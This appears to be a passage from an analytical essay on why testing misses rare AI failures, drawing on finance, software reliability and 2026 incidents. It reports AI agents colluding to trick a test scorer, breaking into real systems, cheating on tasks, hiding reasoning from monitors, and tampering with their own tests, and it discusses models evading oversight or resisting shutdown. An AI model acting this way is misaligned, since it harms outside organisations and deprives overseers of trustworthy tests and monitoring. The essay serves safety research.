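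Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict how the reward model internally represents typical answers. A large prediction error suggests that an answer is unusual, so they subtracted the error from the answer's score. Accuracy then peaked at 82.6 percent and was still 81.1 percent when choosing among 512 answers. On a set of harder reasoning problems, the penalty raised accuracy with 512 answers from 1.7 percent to 11 percent. Ignoring the reward model's score and picking the least unusual answer raised it to 22.1 percent, so using the score lowered accuracy on these problems.

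This kind of caution can reduce hidden risk when the risk comes with unusual behavior. In the WingBench study, one agent detected that its predictions were too optimistic and began to penalize wings that differed greatly from known designs. Its best wing's efficiency then rose slightly, from 33.15 to 33.40. But the penalty would not catch a shortcut that looks ordinary in 9,999 of 10,000 tasks. Penalizing every model equally for untested risks would not change the ranking.

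Another approach is to demand stronger evidence before making a change. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) proposes choosing decisions based on both their expected benefit and the chance that separate data will confirm it. This favors smaller departures from current practice. It guards against choices that looked good by luck, but can give up some of the expected benefit. Hu and Tang found that requiring new instructions to pass a strict significance test reduced real improvement on general questions by 7.4 points for one model and 12.3 for another. None of the stricter rules they tried reliably beat keeping the top scorer.

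### Retraining until a safety test passes

Developers can also use a test to reject unsafe models and train new ones until one passes. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives an example with misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Suppose 10 percent of training attempts produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned models would pass, so a model that passes has a 50 percent chance of being aligned.

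If every attempt is independent, this figure is the same whether the model passes on the first attempt or the tenth. But retrying still makes the developer more likely to release a misaligned model. A developer who tries only once has a 9 percent chance of releasing one and an 82 percent chance of having nothing to release. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will always release something, and it will be misaligned half the time.

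Retrying becomes misleading if the attempts are not really new. Suppose a developer makes small changes that leave a model's goals as they were but give it another chance to pass by luck. A misaligned model then has a 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent, chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. An aligned model is almost certain to pass. The probability that a model that passes within ten attempts is aligned is only

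0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.65) = 15 percent.

Attempts can also fail for a shared reason. Suppose the developer's methods are equally likely to produce aligned models 20 percent of the time or never. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. But if the developer keeps trying until a model passes, that model has only a 35 percent chance of being aligned, because methods that never work will eventually produce a false pass. If the first ten attempts fail and the eleventh passes, the eleventh model has only a 19 percent chance of being aligned. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues without these numbers that each failure is also evidence that the methods are bad.

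The original post warns most strongly against using the test during training. If training rewards a model for passing, a misaligned model may learn to pass without changing its goals. In the example, the probability that the model is aligned would then be about 10 percent, the same as without the test. The post's claim that this approach is doomed seems too strong. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that models trained with a lie detector could become honest or learn to evade it, depending on the detector's accuracy and the training method.

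The reply gives a formula for comparing the two approaches:

odds that a passing model is aligned = odds before the test × (chance that an aligned model passes / chance that a misaligned model passes).

Training on the test usually makes the last ratio worse, but it may improve the odds that a model is aligned before the test. Suppose it raised the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 percent and made every model pass. The test would be useless, but the developer would still do better than by discarding failures, which gives a share of 50 percent. However, the developer could no longer use the test to find out whether training had raised the share of aligned models.

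*Safin-1.5* (2026) describes a system that collects attacks that make a model behave unsafely, then tries different ways of retraining the model to resist them. It keeps the version with the largest safety gain among those that pass fixed checks on the model's existing safety and general abilities. The system then collects new attacks and repeats the process, stopping when no version passes. New attacks make it harder for a model to succeed by resisting only the old ones, but the largest measured gain in each round is probably still partly luck.

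Even completely independent attempts help little if the test barely distinguishes good models from bad ones. In the example with 100 models, 20 percent have a shortcut that fails once in 10,000 tasks. If the developer ignores the scores and draws models at random until one completes 1,000 tasks without a disaster, that model still has an 18 percent chance of having the flaw.

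## How much testing can say about rare failures of AI systems

A model that completes 1,000 tasks without a disaster may still have the shortcut from the last section, which fails once in 10,000 tasks. The rarer the failure, the more clean tests a developer needs to be confident that a model doesn't have it. The tests also have to resemble the model's real work, or even a very large number may reveal little.

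### The bound from tests without a failure

Suppose a model fails each task with probability *p*, and the result of one task has no influence on another. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

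*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model completes a test of *n* tasks without failing, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below 3/*n*, because a model with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95 percent of such tests. For 1,000 tasks, the limit is 0.3 percent. If the model then handles a billion tasks, the test result is compatible with as many as three million failures.

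| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a billion tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 300 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero. A developer's estimate should also depend on what they knew before the test. In the last section's example, 20 percent of models have the shortcut. If a randomly chosen model completes about 32,000 tasks without failing, the chance that it has the shortcut falls to 1 percent.

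The cost of a failure determines how low the failure rate has to be. If each task earns one cent and a failure costs $1 million, the model loses money on average unless it fails less than once in 100 million tasks. Showing that its failure rate is that low would take 300 million tests without a failure. Investors in funds have even less evidence, since ten years without a crash only rule out crash rates above 26 percent a year.

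### An old problem in software engineering

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of such software because the testing would take too long. To show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand computers 342 years of continuous running.

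One possible shortcut is to have separate teams write versions of the same program, then run the versions side by side. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if 1 percent of failures affect both versions, they will fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli argued that engineers cannot assume independence. To check it, engineers would have to count joint failures, which are as rare as the failures they were trying to rule out.

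Littlewood similarly found, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. The international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software with the strictest safety requirements. But according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognizes that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

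### Tests that miss the conditions of use

The 3/*n* bound applies only to tasks like the ones in the test. Suppose a developer runs a million ordinary tasks without a failure, which puts the failure rate on such tasks below 3 in a million. Suppose also that in real use, one task in 1,000 is impossible to complete as written, and the model does something harmful in 30 percent of those cases. Its overall failure rate is then 3 in 10,000, a hundred times the bound. Additional tests on ordinary tasks would lower the bound and make it even more misleading.

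The same gap exists if a model can recognize tests and behaves better in them. The developer then learns only how the model behaves when it recognizes a test, no matter how many tests of that kind they run.

### Faults that every copy shares

The bound also assumes that trials are independent, and a test may contain far fewer independent trials than tasks. If a test of 1,000 tasks consists of ten groups of near-duplicates, and the model treats near-duplicates alike, the developer has run only ten independent trials. If the model then passes every task, the upper bound on its failure rate is 26 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

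Running more copies of a model doesn't help measure the risk of an event that can affect them all. Suppose a company runs a million copies for 30 days without a failure. On average, once in 1,000 days, a change in a website that they all use makes a tenth of them fail. The chance that no such change happens in 30 days is 97 percent. The company has a million clean records but only 30 trials for this danger, one for each day, and those trials rule out only changes that happen more often than about one day in ten.

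If the copies failed independently at the same average rate, about 100 would fail on the first day, and the problem would be obvious. The common shock instead causes 100,000 failures at once, probably long after the test has ended.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has far more real-world exposure than most AI systems could get in a test. By mid-2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. The company calculated that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 percent, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, or one every 1.5 million miles. With that many crashes, chance alone would move the measured rate by only about 15 percent either way.

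An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed much less often than human drivers. They had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). An average over all three cities would be a poor forecast for a new city with streets like San Francisco's.

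The record provides less evidence about rarer events. Human drivers in America average roughly one fatal crash every 100 million miles. To show a lower rate, the cars would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash, more than the whole fleet had driven.

In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a stretch closed for construction. One tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. The company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that by the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix.

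Despite these events, the injury record is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers in ordinary traffic. But when several cars running the same software make the same mistake at the same closure, their errors are closer to one failure than to several. For this kind of failure, the number of unusual closures the cars have encountered matters more than the number of miles, and it could be small even in 271 million miles.

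### Forecasting failures that a test has not produced

Few developers can collect millions of realistic trials before releasing a model, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by researchers at Anthropic, measures each question's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a particular harmful behavior. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, a question that it refuses in an ordinary test may still have an elicitation probability of one in 1,000.

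Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of questions grows. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that one question in *n* exceeds, then −ln *Q*(*n*) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

Suppose a test of 1,000 questions shows that one question in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01 percent, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1 percent. Then −ln *Q* falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is 0.75 times as large. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives 5.18 for one question in 10,000, and once more gives 3.89 for one in 100,000. The forecast for the most dangerous of 100,000 questions is therefore a probability of about 2 percent.

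The researchers fitted the trend to the ten highest probabilities in each test. They tested the method on questions meant to extract dangerous chemical and biological information from Claude models. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72 percent were that accurate. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

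A tenfold error is large for a company deciding whether to release a model, but the company would have learned much less from a clean test with no forecast. The method also shows how small risks add up. If each of a million questions has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, at least one harmful answer is almost certain.

The main weakness is that Jones and colleagues drew the test questions and the later questions from the same source. Real users may ask different things, and attackers adapt. The researchers also checked forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many questions as the test contained, so nobody knows how accurate a forecast for billions of questions would be.

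### Estimating very small probabilities

Related research tries to measure the probability of a specified failure directly, which *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) calls low-probability estimation. The paper notes that if the probability is far below 1/*n*, a sample of *n* outputs will almost always contain no failures, so a researcher can't tell from the sample whether the probability is one in 10 billion or 10 billion times smaller.

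One solution is to divide the path to a failure into stages. If an output must pass four stages to become a failure, and one in 100 passes each stage, the overall probability is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = one in 100 million.

Researchers can estimate each factor from a few thousand samples if they can start new samples from those that passed the previous stage. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses such a method for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It also proposes a new way to score these estimates, because underestimates can hide a real danger and overestimates cause false alarms.

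A model's internal activity can guide the search for rare failures. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use this activity to judge which unfinished answers are most likely to end in a given failure, and take more samples that continue those answers. They found this more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling, and it requires no extra training.

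*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tests such estimates on models trained further for a particular purpose. With 1,024 labeled outputs, the estimates mostly agreed with direct counts down to a few failures in 100,000. A test of 1,024 outputs that found no failures would only have put the rate below about 300 in 100,000. The paper also shows that estimates from reweighted samples can be far too low if the samples barely cover the failures, or far too high if one rare failure dominates the result.

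These methods can replace much brute-force testing, but researchers still have to specify the failure they are looking for and the inputs that might cause it. In the summer of 2026, two AI companies discovered serious failures under conditions they had not meant to create.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

Both companies were running cybersecurity tests, in which a model with its usual safeguards off tries to break into a practice system. In July 2026, OpenAI's models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on computers by themselves, when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

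OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. But about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

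In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents involving seven test runs of its Claude models. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models then broke into real organizations' systems. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies checking new packages.

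The failure rate depends on which runs we count. Anthropic initially found three of the incidents, covering six runs, among 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found those three incidents and the fourth, but no others. Anthropic also built simulated tests that recreated the main conditions of the incidents, including a task with no permitted solution.

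| Runs counted | Harmful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in the wider search | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| Test runs with possible internet access | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Simulated repeats with Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 4 in 5 |

Most of the transcripts in the top row never put a model in a situation where this failure could happen, so that row is not good evidence that this family of models is extremely reliable. The bottom row should not be taken as the rate in real tests either, because Anthropic's automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior and the models were in a simulation. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in 31 and 33 percent of runs, but only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

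### Random failures or predictable responses

At OpenAI, these failures were concentrated on tasks that no model had ever solved, whereas random failures should have been spread roughly evenly over all tasks. The test had 898 tasks, of which 198 were unsolved, and some of those were probably impossible. These 22 percent of tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work.

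The agents also did not fail independently. Redwood Research, whose chief scientist took part in METR's investigation, reports that more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it. An evaluator who counted 700 separate failures would be counting one shared failure 700 times. In one of Anthropic's incidents, agents in four runs of the same test all mistook the same real company for the fictional target.

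Chance still affected how individual runs ended. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack after it identified its target as real. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped only about 5 percent of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the original outcome may have been lucky.

OpenAI attributes its incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". That fairly describes the conditions, but harmful behavior was common once they were in place. The incidents therefore look more like predictable responses to unusual conditions than random accidents.

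The companies also had some warning. OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages in May, and later that month an internal team noticed some of this activity and unauthorized internet access. In late June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a similar test, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI learned only after the attack, when it reviewed old records, that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more frequent during one of the training runs behind the main model. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies before these became public.

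Anthropic had reported milder forms of the same behavior in earlier models, such as reckless searches for passwords. But its pre-release checks did not reveal how severe the problem was in Claude Mythos 5. The checks had never included a cybersecurity task that had no permitted solution and contained mixed signs of whether it was real.

Selection can add to the danger when a model's benefits are easier to see before release than its risks. Anthropic chose between two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one of which had trained on exercises that taught it to accept failure instead of getting around a legitimate obstacle. Employees found the version without this training much more usable. It did slightly worse on the safety tests of the time, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released it, and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably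 made the model more misaligned.

### Testing the unusual conditions directly

Developers can find rare failures with few tests if they know which conditions to create. Suppose a condition arises in one task in a million, and the model does something harmful in 80 percent of those tasks. A test of 100,000 ordinary tasks would have a 92 percent chance of missing the problem. Ten tests under that condition would have about a one in 10 million chance of missing it.

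Anthropic has added impossible cybersecurity tasks and similar scenarios to its standard checks. This should catch the failures of 2026 if they recur, but the company says other gaps probably remain. Results can also depend on the test setup. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

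Companies can also monitor models while they work, so that a failure the tests missed does less damage. This helps most if the monitor and the model don't fail for the same reason. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, would have flagged only about 1 percent of Claude Mythos 5's actions in the most serious incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about half of them.

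## Where the comparison between finance and AI holds and where it fails

OpenAI and Anthropic learned how dangerous their models could be in unusual conditions mostly after the models had done harm, much as LTCM's investors learned about the fund's risk. We can test how far this comparison holds by restating the argument about funds in terms of AI models' dispositions, meaning their tendencies to act in certain ways in certain circumstances.

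| | Funds | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| What people observe | Returns over a few calm years | Scores on tests that rarely trigger the failure |
| Why the risky choice looks better | It collects a premium for bearing a rare loss | A dangerous disposition also helps with ordinary tasks |
| What follows good results | Money, promotion and imitation | Further training, release and wider use |
| How it ends | The strategy grows until the crash | The disposition spreads until it does serious harm |

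Developers keep and release models that score well, and their tests can easily miss rare failures. It is much less certain that dangerous dispositions help with ordinary tasks.

### When a dangerous disposition raises the score

An option buyer pays the seller to take on tail risk, but nothing directly rewards a model for being dangerous. Selection therefore favors a dangerous disposition only if it also raises the model's score, as the shortcut does in the example with 100 models.

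A model's willingness to cause harm can sometimes raise its test score, much as hidden tail risk can raise a fund's returns. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed that summer's incidents partly to its models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". A model like this keeps going where a more careful one gives up, and a test that checks only the final result rewards it. METR assessed AI agents at four large companies in early 2026. According to URIBurner's summary of the assessment, *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), 16 percent of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. If a model completes 50 of 100 hard tasks and cheats on 8 of those 50, an equally capable honest model would score between 42 and 50, depending on how many of the 8 it could complete without cheating. A developer who can't detect the cheating will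 therefore tend to choose the model that cheats.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that maintains a power grid's software and is scored partly on the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also alters the simulator that tests the software, so the tests still pass.

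Suppose an AI agent's changes to a power grid cut outages, which cost $1 million each, from ten a year to two, but raise the yearly chance of a $5 billion blackout from 0.1 to 1 percent. The agent is a tail seller, because it raises the average yearly cost from $15 million to $52 million but seems to have improved the grid in 99 years out of 100.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the company Goodfire AI, argues more generally that training rewards the wrong dispositions. A model that shared its developers' values would sometimes accept a lower score. For instance, it would tell human raters something unwelcome, and if raters prefer agreeable answers, it would score lower than a model that flatters them.

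Other dangerous dispositions do not raise a model's score. A model that would sabotage safety research only when sure of escaping detection might behave perfectly in every test, so selection would neither favor nor remove it. Some dispositions lower the score, since customers soon notice an agent that deletes their files. Plain incompetence is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues point out that a grid agent acting at random would struggle even to get a software change accepted.

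The comparison with tail selling works best for recklessness, cheating and flattery. Anthropic's release of the more usable of two versions of Claude Mythos 5 fits the comparison well, but it is only one company's choice.

### Failures that depend on opportunity

A model's harmful act may depend on whether the model has the means to do harm and recognizes that it does, whereas a stock market crash doesn't depend on whether a particular fund is ready for it. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which a model could successfully act against its developers' wishes. He calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers have to make sure that a model will reject catastrophic options, but they can't safely test this by offering it a real one.

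The chance of harm on any one task is then a product:

chance of a real opportunity × chance that the model recognizes it × chance that the model takes it.

Suppose a model detects every opportunity to do harm and acts on half of them, but only one task in 10 million offers one. It has a 95 percent chance of completing a million tasks without doing harm. Its developer then connects it to more systems, and one task in 1,000 offers an opportunity. The model now does harm once in 2,000 tasks, 10,000 times as often as before, although its disposition has not changed.

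Risk in finance can also depend on a fund's own circumstances. In Thurner and colleagues' simulated market, the aggressive funds became dangerous only once they were large. But the chance that an option pays out does not depend on whether investors are watching. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test is more like Gregoire Tournant, the Allianz manager who hid risk from investors, than an honest option seller.

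How much a clean record proves therefore depends on whether models can hide misbehavior. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), treats this as the most important claim in the August report.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerously misaligned. If the developer's checks would expose 90 percent of such models, a clean result lowers the chance to 1.1 percent. If such models hide well enough that the checks would expose only 10 percent of them, a clean result lowers it only to 9.1 percent.

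Anthropic also expects that a misaligned model would usually attempt harm several times, giving Anthropic's monitors several chances to catch it. A monitor that catches half of all attempts will catch at least one of five 97 percent of the time, if the attempts are independent. A single irreversible act gives the monitor only one chance. A capable model might also act when monitoring is weakest, in which case its attempts would not be independent. Anthropic argues separately that it would probably stop irreversible harm too, but the guide's author finds many of the arguments "hand-wavy".

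The evidence on whether models hide their misbehavior is mixed. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents it described in September 2026. But *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists attempts to cover up forbidden actions among the notable misbehavior of Claude and other AI systems.

### Copies that fail together

Relying on many copies of one model averages out risk much less than spreading money across independent funds does, because a common shock can make the copies fail together.

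Suppose a thousand hospitals each use an AI system with a 1 percent chance of a serious failure every year. If the systems fail independently, about ten hospitals are affected in a typical year, and others can take their patients. If all the hospitals use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the average is still ten failures a year, but all thousand systems fail in one year out of 100 and none fail in the other 99. In the year they fail, no hospital can take another's patients.

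Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure. Nobody seems to have measured how often copies of a widely used model fail together. Buying from several developers would help only if their models fail for different reasons, which is not guaranteed. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both broke into real systems during tests in the same summer.

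Copies can also exchange information, as OpenAI's agents did, so when one copy discovers a weakness, the others soon learn of it. But a developer who finds a fault can correct every copy, whereas LTCM's partners had no power over the funds that had imitated their trades.

### What developers can see inside a model

AI developers can put a model through the same situation thousands of times, examine its internal activity and retrain it before anyone uses it, whereas investors can't replay the 1990s to find out how often LTCM would have failed.

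*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool for translating activations, the lists of numbers inside a language model as it works, into text. One model writes the text, and another tries to reconstruct the numbers from the text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the text must contain information about what the numbers represent.

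While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the researchers used the tool to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. AI auditors with the tool were also better at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. For an investor, the equivalent would be reading a manager's private thoughts about a trade. But the tool's training does not directly reward explanations for being true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

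Developers' statements from late 2026 show that this advantage is still limited. Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, fears that reading a model's answers and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models improve, because more of their thinking may happen without appearing in the text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

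Tools that read activations could make up for some of this loss, but Anthropic's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already given up the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering whole models.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer captured gains in ability. In its risk report, the company acknowledges that models might recognize tests more often than it believes, and that their tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. Anthropic has also written that simulated deployments never perfectly replicate real ones.

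AI customers are in much the same position as hedge fund investors, because they see far less than the developer does. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the report for METR using only the report itself, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. They expect to work under different terms in future. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) found the report moderately reassuring in *Anthropic Risk Report*, assuming the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

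### Selection after the loss

Selection among funds continues after a crash because other funds survive and their managers can learn from the one that failed. AI companies have also been able to learn from their failures so far, as Anthropic did when it added new tests after the 2026 incidents.

A catastrophe from which people could not recover would end this process. Nobody can estimate the risk of such an event by counting past cases, because any surviving observer will find none. If the risk were 1 percent a year, people would have a 37 percent chance of surviving a century, and their records would then show no such catastrophe, just as they would if the risk were zero. Investors can reduce a peso problem by collecting data until the rare event appears, but this method does not work for a catastrophe that people cannot recover from.

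Few AI failures would be so severe. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish recoverable disasters, however terrible, from extinction, irreversible collapse and the permanent loss of human influence over the future. They note that people live in many places and can adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain why attempts to stop the harm, survive it and recover from it would all fail.

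Companies may take too much of this risk even when they disclose it. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares in October 2026, it warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing. One of those risks is that models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place.

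But shareholders can't lose more than they invest. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $50 trillion of harm, its shareholders would bear at most 2 percent of that harm as owners. Its share price would therefore reflect only a small part of the danger.

### Feedback on competence and on values

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, expects trouble even from a model that has passed every test. He argues that a model's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behavior will, because feedback from the world corrects errors of competence but not values.

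Soares argues that many different tasks teach the same general lessons about accurate, useful thinking, so minds with different starting points tend to learn to think well. He sees no similar tendency for their goals to become the ones their developers want, since good thinking serves almost any goal. Natural selection, for example, favored ancestors who left more offspring, but the humans it produced enjoy sex for its own sake and invented condoms.

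Soares therefore predicts a "sharp left turn", in which a model becomes highly capable in areas far beyond its training. Safeguards such as a trained willingness to be shut down would then fail, because shutdown would prevent the model from achieving its goals.

The Goodfire essay illustrates the difference with two flaws that a model might pick up in training. One is a habit of starting answers to logarithm problems with a 2. If the model uses a wrong answer to simulate a suspension bridge, the simulation works badly, and the model can trace the error and correct it. The other is a desire to make people psychologically dependent on it. Acting on this desire does not make any calculation fail, and if the model examines the desire, it will judge the desire by the values it already has.

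Marklund and colleagues give a mathematical version of the problem. They consider an agent that understands its environment perfectly and pursues a fixed measure of good outcomes. To avoid catastrophe, that measure must contain at least

(1 / *a*) × *D*

bits of information about what people want. Here *a* is the highest average chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one specific outcome. *D* is the relative entropy between the lowest acceptable value and roughly the value the agent would produce by pursuing an arbitrary goal.

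If these two values are 0.5 and 0.01, *D* is about 2.3 bits. If *a* is one in a billion, the measure needs at least 2.3 billion bits. If each choice between two outcomes provides one bit, people would have to make 2.3 billion choices.

The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another, which is far from true of human preferences. Marklund and colleagues argue that treating similar outcomes alike is unlikely to solve the problem, but they leave a fuller treatment to later work. Their result supports Soares's concern only for an extremely competent agent that pursues a fixed goal.

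### What selection among many agents can teach

Hidden tail risk complicates the claim that real-world results correct errors in competence. LTCM's partners were highly skilled, but for four years their results gave them little reason to doubt their estimate of how their trades would move together. Someone who underestimates a once-in-a-lifetime disaster gets no correction until it happens, and may then have no chance to use the lesson.

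Selection among many agents can sometimes produce behavior that no single agent learns from its own experience. In Brennan and Lo's model, each individual lives through only one period, but the type that takes over is suited to a mixture of good and bad periods.

Selection can act on values too. If dishonest traders cheat their business partners and the partners leave, those traders may disappear from the market even if none of them reforms. Soares's distinction is therefore too sharp when bad values cause losses for those who hold them. But this feedback favors the values that keep a trader in business, so a trader whose dishonesty harms only strangers may do very well.

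Rare losses provide this feedback only if they come often enough. Suppose that in each generation of AI models, the use of models with a dangerous disposition grows 10 percent relative to the use of safe ones. In a generation when the disposition does serious harm, its relative use falls by 90 percent instead. If *q* is the chance of such a generation, selection removes the disposition in the long run only if

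(1 − *q*) ln 1.1 + *q* ln 0.1 < 0.

This requires *q* to be more than about 4 percent, or one generation in 25. If the harm comes once in 40 generations, the disposition keeps spreading over the long run despite occasional collapses. Even if the harm comes once in 20, the disposition could grow from 10 to 43 percent of all use during 20 harmless generations.

If a new generation arrives every six months, 25 generations take more than twelve years. By the time the harm comes, developers may have changed their methods so much that what they learn from it no longer applies to the models they are building. Selection can therefore reduce only harms that recur before methods change too much. Even then, safe models must be available when the harm comes, and people must be able to choose them afterwards.

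### Replies to Soares

Critics object that developers are much better placed than natural selection because they can choose a model's training data, examine its internal activity and correct it when it misbehaves. Soares agrees that people who foresee the difficulties have a better chance than natural selection did, but he thinks the proposals so far are unpromising.

Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* reviews the dispute and also presents the opposite case, that good values carry over farther than abilities. One reason is that human writing contains a lot of information about what people value, while acting effectively in the world is hard. The usual reply is that a model can accurately predict what people value without having those values.

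Byrnes, who ends up mostly pessimistic, attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how independently AI will act. This seems right, because supervisors can keep giving a model feedback on its values, while a model that learns on its own mostly gets feedback on whether its plans work.

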